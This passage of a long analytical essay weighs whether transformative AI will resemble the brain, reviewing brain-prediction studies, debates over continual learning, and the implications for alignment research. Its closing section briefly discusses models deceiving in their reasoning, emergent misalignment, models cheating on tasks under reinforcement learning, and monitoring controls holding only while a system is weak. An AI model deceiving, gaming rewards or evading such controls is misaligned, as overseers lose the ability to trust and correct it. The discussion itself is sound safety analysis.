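1. Researchers show people or animals a set of images, videos or sentences and record their brain activity.
2. They give the same material to the network and record the activity of the units in one layer.
3. Using part of the data, they find the weights that best predict each brain measurement as a weighted sum of the units' activity.
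4. They keep those weights fixed and predict the brain's responses to the rest of the material.
5. They divide the resulting score by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score anyone could get from such noisy recordings.

Suppose the network's predictions correlate at 0.3 with the recordings and the ceiling is 0.5. The network scores 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A laboratory that reports explained variance would square both numbers first and get 0.09/0.25, or 36%, from the same data. Even a score of 100% would mean only that the network predicts everything predictable in that dataset.

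A second method, representational similarity analysis, needs no fitted weights. Researchers measure how differently the brain responds to each pair of images, do the same for the network, and check whether the two sets of differences match. The score goes up if, for example, pictures of two dogs produce similar activity in both systems while pictures of a dog and a bridge produce very different activity in both.

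### Vision models

Before 2021, the networks that best predicted activity in the visual cortex had mostly learned from millions of labelled photographs, which no infant receives. That year, Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues tested networks that learned without labels. The most successful used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image and different ones to other images.

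Talia Konkle and George Alvarez summarise the results in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*. The contrastive networks matched the label-trained ones at predicting single neurons in the monkey visual areas V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex. They also did better than networks trained to reconstruct images, add colour to them or predict the next video frame. When Zhuang's team trained a contrastive network on video from cameras worn by babies, its predictions lost some accuracy but kept most of it.

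These results removed one objection to convergence by showing that a network could develop brain-like representations from experience an animal could plausibly have. But two very different kinds of training produced equally good scores, so the scores couldn't show which kind the brain uses.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. The study compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. With fitted weights, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Meta's V-JEPA 2 scored highest overall, but models with different structures, training data and objectives did about as well. Another person's scan is also fairly easy to beat because it is noisy. The average of the other nine people's scans predicted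 brain activity substantially better than a single person's scan did.

Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. Each visual region has its own pattern of similarity to the others, and this pattern is stable across people. A model of V1, which handles simple features such as edges, should therefore match V1 well and be a weaker match for regions that handle complex objects. Every model fell short of the brain-to-brain standard on this test, and the V-JEPA models did poorly for most regions despite their high scores on the ordinary test.

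They also cite a 2025 finding by Drew Linsley and colleagues that better performance in computer vision no longer brings greater similarity to the brain. This is a problem for the contravariance principle, which implies that models should keep becoming more like the brain as they improve. Höfling and colleagues suggest that earlier gains in similarity may have reflected general regularities of natural images, which any good vision system has to pick up.

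### Language models

In the most influential study of language models, also from 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in one dataset. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better. Even untrained transformers scored surprisingly well, which suggested that their structure was itself brain-like. Schrimpf's team concluded that AI researchers were "rapidly converging on architectures" that might capture important parts of human language processing.

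Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three datasets and found a serious flaw in how Schrimpf's team had split them. The split was random, so some sentences from a passage could be in the training set while their neighbours were in the test set. Brain activity changes slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the words, so neighbouring recordings look alike. A model can exploit this by learning which recordings were close together in time.

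Hadidi and colleagues tested how much this mattered by building a baseline that contained no information about language and only gave similar representations to sentences that were close together. With random splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. When they held out whole passages instead, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed above the baseline's, so the model did contain some real information about the brain's responses.

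They next asked how much of that information was simple. Their second baseline recorded the position of each word or sentence and the rate at which words arrived. For one dataset they added GloVe, an older method that gives every word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. They measured the overlap with GPT-2 XL like this:

share explained by the baseline = 1 − (score of both together − score of the baseline) / score of the language model

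For example, suppose the baseline explains 9% of the variation in brain activity, the language model explains 10%, and both together explain 10.5%. The language model adds 1.5 percentage points to the baseline, which is 15% of what it explains alone, so the baseline accounts for the other 85%. In the real data, the baselines accounted for over 85%, over 80% and nearly 100% of what GPT-2 XL explained. Position and word rate alone accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL explained, which removes most of the reason to think that the transformer's structure is naturally brain-like.

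Hadidi and colleagues also tested the link with next-word prediction on these datasets. When they held out whole passages and excluded simple models such as GloVe, models that predicted text better did not reliably predict brain activity better.

These results damage the 2021 study but don't discredit the whole field. The datasets covered only ten, five and five people. Hadidi and colleagues also reviewed 28 studies that used other data, and only one had used random splits. Samuel Nastase, a neuroscientist who works on such studies, called the criticism "unequivocally correct" in his *Open reviews* (2025), but warned readers not to extend it too far. He noted that Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had found that models better at predicting text were also better at predicting brain activity, using scans of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95. Other researchers found the same in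 a few people who had each listened to five hours of stories.

Another reanalysis, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), had more negative results. It made 414 comparisons between language models and brain recordings. The model beat a simple baseline in 196 of them, but none survived stricter controls, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time. Jia also ran one of the tests with real brain activity in place of the language model. The brain activity passed in one dataset but, overall, failed in another. This makes the negative result for the second dataset hard to interpret, because a model could fail the test even if it were like a brain.

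Two other studies favour a real connection. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared ordinary language models with three similar transformers trained on other kinds of data, and found that the correlations were specific to models trained on human language. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity badly while preserving their ability to predict text. The models then did worse on language tasks, especially those involving grammar and meaning.

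The researchers concluded that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but there is a simpler explanation. Brain activity during reading depends partly on a sentence's grammar and meaning, so training a model to lose whatever predicts that activity would probably remove information about both, even if the model and the brain process them quite differently.

These studies support a modest convergence between language models and brains. Both represent some of the same information about language, but much less of the match is specific to language models than the highest early scores suggested.

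### Why similar representations leave the learning rule and drives open

Even a perfect match in activity would show only what a system represents after learning. Suppose two people fit a straight line to the same points. One uses an exact formula, and the other nudges the line's slope and height until the error stops falling. They get the same line, so nobody could tell from it which method each person used. Similarly, two networks could learn much the same representations with different learning rules.

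The brain's learning goal is also hard to infer. A language model that learns to predict the next word could match the brain well even if the brain learns with a different goal. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth offer an explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024). A model trained to predict text discovers a wide range of useful features of language, and a brain could use those features whatever its own learning goal.

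Fitting weights weakens the inference further because it lets each model adapt to the data. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this for models of human judgements by generating data from a known network and checking whether the usual procedure could identify it. Sometimes a different network fit best, an error that researchers couldn't detect this way with real brains because they don't know the right answer in advance.

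Similar behaviour has the same limitation. A 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that language models wrote longer chains of reasoning on problems that took people longer to solve. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (2026) that this correlation doesn't show that models and people reason in the same way. Almost any solver, including a pocket calculator doing long division, does more work on harder problems.

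This evidence bears least on drives. A hungry mouse and a frightened one can use the same representation of a cat-shaped object for different purposes. Most brain-prediction studies record the cortex while someone watches or listens, so they seldom measure the hypothalamus and brainstem circuits that Byrnes thinks determine what an animal wants. A high score for predicting brain activity could therefore be evidence that AI has learned cortex-like representations, but not that it has brain-like motives.

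### Does a language model trained with rewards already resemble the brain?

Large language models learn first from text and then, often, from rewards. This broadly resembles Byrnes's picture of a general learner guided by a separate steering signal.

In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) recorded up to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice learning to connect images with rewards. Most of the changes in neural activity also appeared in mice that had seen the same images without any reward. Only the rewarded mice developed a signal towards the front of the visual cortex that rose in anticipation of the reward. The visual cortex thus seems to learn a lot from experience alone, with reward adding something more specific.

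The review *Brain-AI convergence* extends this argument to language. According to the review, people can learn language abilities that researchers once thought had to be innate. If so, learning from unlabelled experience could be important in both language models and people.

But the likeness fails in several places:

- Imitation: a language model learns to write what a person wrote next. A child may also predict the next word, but, as Byrnes emphasises, predicting what someone will say doesn't make her say it herself.
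- Timing: a language model usually learns in separate stages that end before use, while an animal predicts, acts and receives signals such as pain and hunger throughout its life.
- The number of signals: developers often combine their judgements of an answer into a single score, while Byrnes's theory has a great many separate signals.
- What the signals respond to: a reward for a language model usually depends on what it wrote, while the brain's rewards, in Byrnes's theory, also depend on what the animal is thinking.
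- The critic: some methods do without one. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, learned by comparing each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question.
- Social and physical knowledge: *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports that GPT-2 XL's predictions of brain activity missed mainly responses connected with social and emotional understanding and physical common sense. Further training on those subjects improved the predictions, so this gap may be smaller in today's models.

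More data could reduce the last difference, which is in what a model knows. The others are in how it learns and what it learns to pursue. Engineers could change some of these without abandoning language models, for example by using more reward signals or giving rewards during use. For now, a language model trained with rewards resembles the brain only in broad outline, as do many systems that otherwise have little in common with a brain.

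### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows why the historical record can affect two easily confused forecasts very differently. One is that neuroscience will guide the next major advance. The other is that the resulting AI will resemble a brain, in the broad sense of being a predictive learner trained by several built-in drives. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

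Suppose someone who knows nothing about the record gives neuroscience a 40% chance of guiding the next advance, which is odds of 2 to 3. She then learns how little it has contributed in recent decades. She thinks there would be a 20% chance of such a poor record if neuroscience were about to guide an advance, and an 80% chance if it were not. Bayes' rule says:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if neuroscience will guide the advance) / (chance of the record if it won't)

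= 2/3 × 0.2/0.8 = 1/6

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of about 14%, so the record has cut her estimate by almost two-thirds. If she blamed many of the failures on unsuitable chips and unfinished science, she might raise the 20% to 50%, and her estimate would then fall only to 29%.

To forecast resemblance, she also needs to consider convergence. Suppose she gives the next system a 60% chance of being brain-like if neuroscience guides it and 50% if it doesn't. The overall chance is:

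- before the record: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 54%
- after the record: 0.14 × 0.6 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 51%

The evidence that sharply lowered the first forecast has barely changed the second, because she expects engineers to reach a brain-like design almost as often without neuroscience as with it. If she put the chance of convergence without borrowing at 10% instead of 50%, the same evidence would lower the chance of resemblance from 30% to 17%. The strength of the historical argument therefore depends on how unlikely AI is to become brain-like without borrowing from neuroscience.

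The calculation assumes that the record affects the chance of resemblance only through the chance of borrowing, which isn't quite right. The record includes cases, such as transformers and shared weights, in which engineers did better by moving away from the brain. These cases are direct evidence against convergence in network structure, so taking them into account would lower the 50%.

The poor record of brain-inspired methods is much weaker evidence about training signals than about structures and learning rules. Researchers have tested many brain-like structures and learning rules against ordinary ones, but hardly anyone has trained a large network with a rich set of brain-like drives and compared it with the usual alternatives.

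## Whether language models can do without brain-like continual learning

Byrnes's forecast depends on language models falling short, which he expects in large part because they stop learning when their training ends. Researchers who expect engineering and scale to determine AI design can reply that models will work around this limit, or that developers will remove it without copying the brain. Experiments could settle much of this dispute, but nobody has run the most useful ones.

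### What counts as continual learning

In a neural network, continual learning normally means that the weights change during use in ways that make the system permanently better at something. In a March 2026 argument, Byrnes sets stricter requirements for what he calls "real" continual learning. The system has to gain new ways of understanding the world as well as new facts, have enough capacity to keep building on what it has learned, and discover things that nobody has shown it. His examples include AlphaZero, which improved over millions of games against itself, and a person who spends twenty years in a new career.

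The table compares continual learning with the workarounds that current language models use. A context window is the text a model can process at one time.

| Method | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning within a context window | The network's temporary activity | Until the text leaves the window |
| Written notes and document search | Text stored outside the network | Until somebody deletes it, but the model has to read it again each time |
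| Periodic retraining | The weights, when developers make a new version | Permanently |
| Continual learning | The weights, during use | Permanently |

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares a chatbot that stores notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a developer can delete a harmful stored document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

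Periodic retraining is harder to separate from continual learning. One reader of Byrnes's argument suggested treating a series of models as a single learner, since developers train each release partly on how people reacted to the last one. Such a series does learn, in jumps that are months apart. But people decide what it learns from, and Byrnes wants to know what models could do without that help. He imagines sealing a large group of human geniuses in a virtual world for the equivalent of 100 years. He thinks they would come out with entirely new fields of science, and that a group of language models sealed in the same way would not.

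### Byrnes's argument about frozen weights

Some researchers hope that a model can pick up the ability to learn by imitating people who are learning. Byrnes thinks this can't work in practice, and he explains why with DeepMind's Atari-playing network:

1. The Atari network starts with random weights and learns the game Breakout over a million rounds of practice. A transformer watches the whole process and learns to predict each move.
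2. Engineers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by making the moves it predicts.
3. If the Atari network continued to practise, it would improve by changing its weights. To keep up, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of millions of those changes using only its temporary activity.
4. Training can only find something that a transformer with fixed weights is able to compute. An imaginary computer with unlimited power could search through every possible program, find the Atari network's learning algorithm and run it. A real transformer ends up with the closest approximation within its reach, and Byrnes sees no reason to expect that to be a second full learning algorithm.

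He concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do over millions of steps is to run it and change real weights. A system that does this is already a continual learner, so a model that imitates one is no longer needed.

Byrnes then applies this to people. He argues that a language model can write like a man named Joe, or like Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but that it can't reproduce how Joe learned well enough to spend years developing a field missing from its training data. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem, because the weights still stop changing when training ends.

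Readers offered counterexamples. One cited a paper in which a transformer trained on another system's learning history seemed to learn faster than that system had. Byrnes replied that the paper's graph probably showed only the early part of the other system's training, so the transformer could have copied strategies that the system found later. He compared this to watching a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game boss and then beating it in two, having learned how to beat the boss but not how to learn. The reader conceded that he had misread the graph.

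Another reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate a method for choosing between slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. However, that method only has to store how often it has tried each machine and how well each one paid, and a network's temporary activity can easily hold that much. Byrnes's argument, by contrast, is about learners with millions or billions of weights.

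The argument seems right for learners of that size, but it isn't enough to support Byrnes's forecast. As he points out, it doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence. It also doesn't apply to a language model whose weights keep changing during use. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights, but he treats this as a separate question. If developers got this to work with ordinary backpropagation, they would have a continual learner without borrowing anything new from the brain.

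### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes's clearest prediction comes from a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. After training, they put one or more linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window. The test is whether the model can answer difficult questions that the books don't answer directly and develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that it couldn't.

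He chose linear algebra because its concepts depend so heavily on one another. A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. To apply the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) to the list (1, 1), multiply each row by the list, number by number, and add up the results:

- first row: 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3
- second row: 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3

The result is (3, 3), which is (1, 1) made three times as long. A list that a matrix only stretches or shrinks is called an eigenvector. To understand that definition, a reader must first understand how a matrix acts on a list, and later chapters build on eigenvectors in turn. For readers with no background, most sentences in the book connect terms they don't understand.

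A student gets past this because her brain changes as she studies. After a few weeks, she begins to understand a sentence that was gibberish to her before. If she could send her notes back in time, they wouldn't help her earlier self much, because that self would still need those weeks of learning. Byrnes thinks a model with frozen weights is always in the earlier self's position, because it processes the textbook and its own notes "with fresh eyes" every time it produces a token.

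Nobody has run this experiment, so he offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data. Language models do worse on unusual private software than on common tasks, and as of March 2026 mathematicians did not credit them with useful new conceptual frameworks. All of this fits his theory, but each piece also has other plausible explanations. New human employees also struggle with unusual private software, and a company would pay for good data even if its models could learn well from a textbook.

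### Can a model learn through what it writes?

The most detailed reply came from a critic who accepted that current models would fail the linear algebra test but doubted that future ones had to. To produce one token, a transformer passes information up through its layers, and nothing can travel back down. A single pass therefore can't work out a concept that takes more successive steps than the network has layers. But each token the model writes is fed back in at the bottom. The critic argued that a model reasoning in writing could work out what a matrix does, write a short explanation and use it as the starting point for the next idea.

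Byrnes answered that written reasoning only makes the textbook longer. The original book presumably already explains matrices well, and he doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra. The critic replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. The model could try several analogies, notice which failed and look for a better one. The critic granted that this might be messy and inefficient, but said the human discovery of linear algebra was too.

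The critic also argued that stored activity can do the job of updated weights. A transformer keeps the keys and values it has calculated for earlier tokens, and later tokens draw on them. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a simplified form of attention can reproduce a step of training exactly. Suppose a model with a single weight, starting at 0, has to learn from two examples: an input of 1 with an output of 2, and an input of 2 with an output of 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of training gives:

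new weight = 0 + 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

For a new input of 3, the trained model predicts 1 × 3 = 3. Attention can get the same answer without changing any weight. It treats the example inputs as keys, the example outputs as values and the new input as the query:

0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

The right answer is 6, so one step isn't enough. A second training step gives a prediction of 4.5 and a third gives 5.25. The transformer needs another layer for each extra step, so a network with 100 layers could imitate about 100 steps in one pass. Byrnes cites the same research and accepts that models can imitate a small number of steps, but he disputes that they can imitate millions.

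Written tokens could add more steps, but a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A million weights stored at 16 bits each contain 16 million bits, so writing out the state of even that small network once would take almost a million tokens. This supports Byrnes's claim that a transformer can't practically imitate a large learner in full. However, the definition of an eigenvector fits in one sentence, so useful concepts may need much less space than the weights of the learner that found them. His stronger claim, that no text could ever teach a frozen model linear algebra, seems overconfident.

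Another reader suggested a small change to the transformer that would let its first layer receive the last layer's output from the previous token. The weights would then only need to contain a method for learning, and the network's activity could hold what it had learned. Byrnes accepts that a network whose internal state contains a billion numbers could in principle imitate another learner. But he doesn't expect training to find such a solution, or the result to run with a reasonable amount of compute.

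The critic's last reply was that automating AI research may need very little new learning, because today's models already know the relevant statistics, computer science and engineering, and many easy improvements remain that need no new concepts. Byrnes, who doubts that language models will invent a new kind of AI, agrees that a lot of skilled work requires no learning in his sense. He thinks someone who had read computer code day and night for a century could finish a typical eight-hour programming task without learning anything new.

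Frozen models could fail Byrnes's test and still be transformative if they can do most economically valuable work by combining what they already know. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks models at roughly the level of early 2026 would have had a transformational impact even if they never learned continually.

### Methods for lasting learning

The argument about frozen weights would not apply if developers let the weights change. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. Mixing old examples into the new training data reduces forgetting, and most other methods confine the changes to a small part of the system.

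Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, a full update contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with the product of two narrow grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. This takes fewer resources but limits how much the model can learn. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for adjusting recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

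Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, removes the separate training run. A second network reads a document and immediately produces a LoRA addition for the language model. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context window. In a test that hid a fact in long passages of text, the method recovered it with almost perfect accuracy, even when the passages were more than four times as long as the model's normal window.

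When a reader cited this as evidence of rapid progress, Byrnes called the ideas "cool" but said they weren't real continual learning. The result does weaken one part of his argument, because it shows that the second network can predict the outcome of many training steps without running them. But finding a hidden fact tests memory, and success at it is weak evidence that a model can build one new concept on another.

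Researchers at MIT tried something closer to self-teaching in 2025 with a system called SEAL. A language model reads a passage, writes its own study material about it and trains on that material. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that improves its later answers. When the model answered questions about a passage it could no longer see, its accuracy was 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 47.0% with SEAL. The model also lost earlier knowledge as it made more updates. It changes its own weights, but the new knowledge came from passages that people had written.

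Google has gone further and changed the architecture. Titans, which its researchers first published in December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model. The main model stays frozen while the memory network keeps learning during use. Leaving out some details, its rule is:

new memory weights = (1 − forgetting rate) × old memory weights − learning rate × slope of the prediction error

A surprising input produces a large error and a steep slope, so the memory changes a lot. An expected one leaves it almost unchanged.

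Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this to a range of speeds. Its fast layers adapt immediately to new information, while its slow layers stay stable to prevent forgetting. The researchers compare this to fast and slow brain waves. According to Transformer, their model, HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But the tests didn't measure whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic settings, and its largest version had 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion in Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

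Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that HOPE probably just forgets a little less. He thinks a real solution would gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was solving. Even Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that what he had described would be enough.

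Some people at Anthropic were more optimistic, including the researcher Sholto Douglas, who predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September with a fixed knowledge cutoff, showed little public sign of this. These methods mostly show that models can store new information in their weights. Nobody has yet shown a model using them to accumulate expertise for months at the scale of a leading model.

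### What "plateau" meant

In 2023 Byrnes wrote a post about the view that language models would plateau before becoming transformative. In June 2026 he said he regretted the word "plateau" but stood by the rest of the post. He now compares language models to chess engines. Stockfish 18 easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, but no version will ever take over the world. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, chess engines would level off at 50% however strong they became. Similarly, he expects language models to improve at many things, perhaps indefinitely, but to stay bad at others that are essential.

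In the discussion that followed, he clarified that he includes models trained with far more reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. He also conceded that language models might be able to take over the world without becoming superintelligent, though he would bet against it.

The correction makes his position more accurate but harder to test, because rising scores now count against it only if they come from tasks he thinks language models can't do. The best tests are tasks that require a model to form new concepts and build on them, so results on these tasks are the ones to look for in the evidence from late 2026.

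### What the Riemann proof shows about new concepts

In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof took 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

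The length is not good evidence of conceptual depth, because a 76,000-line version, less than 1/200 as long, appeared five days later. Alpöge's account of how he and Claude worked is more useful.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a letter in which Alpöge says he had been combining two very different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the right comparison with the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof derives from a method of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which relies on a property called multiplicity that has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, or 1,000 for the first million numbers.

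Byrnes could call this a new combination of old concepts, since Stepanov's method and theta lifts both existed already. He had also pointed out in March that models can use Lean to check their proofs, while people developed mathematics for thousands of years without such a tool. But mathematicians also mostly combine old ideas. If combining them can extend as far as the Riemann hypothesis, then the range of work that Byrnes says requires real continual learning is much smaller than it seemed.

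The dates may be a bigger problem for him. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November. Alpöge describes one of the two ideas in the simplified setting as "already new and shocking". Unless Anthropic trained the model again in those six weeks, Claude was probably working with at least one important idea that was missing from its weights. That is much less than learning a whole field of unfamiliar, connected concepts, but it suggests that a model can do more with new ideas in its context window than the linear algebra argument implies.

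OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how much language models can do with written notes. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises the company's account, in which about 10,000 copies of a model worked in parallel for 88 hours before proposing a solution. They fed an intermediate result about a simpler set of equations back into the search, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed insights between groups. Together they did about 880,000 hours of work, or a century for a single copy. None of this requires the model's weights to change. It is a small version of Byrnes's sealed data centre, in which he imagined a whole population working for a century, but the copies did build on their own discoveries.

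People still contribute a lot that is easy to overlook. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes an earlier result related to the Riemann hypothesis, for which an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. It also warns that simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model and checking its answers.

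It will take time to find out whether the Riemann proof contains a new concept. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to extract its ideas and rebuild them in their own terms. One sceptic of language models has said he would be surprised if mathematicians took many concepts directly from a model's reasoning and used them to develop further theory. That seems a fair test, and the Riemann proof is an obvious case for it.

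### Long tasks and open-ended tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

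Byrnes can explain these results in the same way as the eight-hour tasks, because a model that has read vast amounts of code needs to learn little from one more project. The explanation gets less convincing as the tasks get longer. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, after another 6.2 doublings, which would take a little under two years. Few people could spend a year on a difficult project without learning things that change how they approach it. If frozen models succeeded at unfamiliar projects of that length, Byrnes would have to conclude either that such projects need no real learning or that written notes can replace it.

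Models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

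Byrnes's theory predicts this pattern, since designing a good evaluation often means finding a new way to think about a problem. A simpler explanation is that developers use reinforcement learning most heavily on tasks that a program can score, so models should be better at those even if they have no general difficulty with new concepts. If so, better training signals for open-ended work might close the gap without any change to the learning algorithm. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, which is some evidence for this explanation.

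There is also evidence from AI research itself, which the critic thought required little new learning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Even a modest acceleration supports the critic, since it means models without lasting learning already make a real contribution to AI research, but it doesn't show that they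 can invent a new paradigm.

### Experiments that would settle more of the dispute

The linear algebra experiment would be the most direct test but hard to run. Linear algebra appears throughout physics, statistics and computing, so removing every trace of it would also remove much of what makes a model useful. A smaller field with few applications would be easier to remove. Researchers could also invent a field, though they would have to show that it wasn't an existing field under new names.

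Either way, they should compare at least two versions of the same model. One would have the textbook only in its context window, with plenty of room for written reasoning, while the other would also train on the textbook. The questions should vary in how many new concepts build on one another. Byrnes's theory implies that the first model would do reasonably well on questions with one or two new concepts but fall far behind the second as the number grew. If more written reasoning kept the two models' scores close, his critic would be mostly right.

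Byrnes proposed a cheaper experiment on imitation. Researchers would train a transformer on the record of another system learning a game, ending the record well before that system stopped improving. They would then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. If it discovered better strategies than any in the record, as the original system would have, it would have learned how to learn. Byrnes expects it to stop improving near the level of the best play in the record.

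A third experiment would use today's strongest models. Two groups of agents would work for several months on the same unfamiliar research problem, with equal computing power and the same freedom to keep notes. One group's weights would stay frozen, and the other group would regularly train on its own results. Independent experts would judge the work without knowing which group produced it. If the frozen group stalled while the other kept improving, then lasting changes to the weights matter as much as Byrnes thinks. But this result would also count against his forecast that AI needs a more brain-like algorithm for continual learning, because the improving group would still be language models trained by backpropagation.

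## What the forecast means for alignment research priorities

Alignment researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Much of their work now relies on features that language models have because they learned from human text. Byrnes expects transformative AI to come from a brain-like learner instead, and if he is right, some of these methods will stop working when they matter most. But researchers who prepare for brain-like AI may spend years on a system nobody builds if he is wrong.

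### Safety methods that depend on human text

A language model starts out by imitating human writing, which gives it usable concepts of honesty and harm. Developers can therefore describe the character they want in a document and train the model towards it, as Anthropic does with its constitution. The model also does much of its reasoning in ordinary words, which developers can read for signs of deception.

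OpenAI's research on "emergent misalignment" is an example of a method that depends on what a model has learned from text. Models can act like different "personas", depending on their training data. When developers train a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, it can start to behave badly in many others. OpenAI's researchers found an internal pattern that becomes more active when this happens, and they could make a model better or worse behaved by weakening or strengthening the pattern. The model had learned the pattern from data that described bad behaviour, so an AI that learned mainly from its own experience might have no such pattern to adjust.

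Some other methods assume much less about how a system learned.

| Method | What it relies on | Would it work on a brain-like learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards a written description of good character | Concepts and personas from human text | Doubtful, even after the system had learned language |
| Reading the chain of reasoning | Reasoning in words | Mostly not, because its thoughts would be internal activity |
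| Adjusting internal patterns | Stable patterns with a known meaning | Perhaps, though the patterns could change as it learned |
| Testing before release | A system that stays the same afterwards | Less well, because it would keep learning |
| Limiting its access and monitoring its actions | Controls that the system can't evade | Yes, while it is weak enough |
| Designing the reward | Training by reward | Yes, and the reward would matter more |

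Language models fall partly on both sides of this division, because developers now also train them heavily with reinforcement learning. *RL creates split personas* argues that a model with enough of this training adopts whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in the current context. This could explain why the same model cheats badly on some tasks and seems well aligned on others. The post offers no new experiments and describes its framing as far from proven. But if it is right, methods that depend on a single humanlike character will become less reliable, even if AI is still built on language models.

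### Reward functions that don't produce ruthless agents

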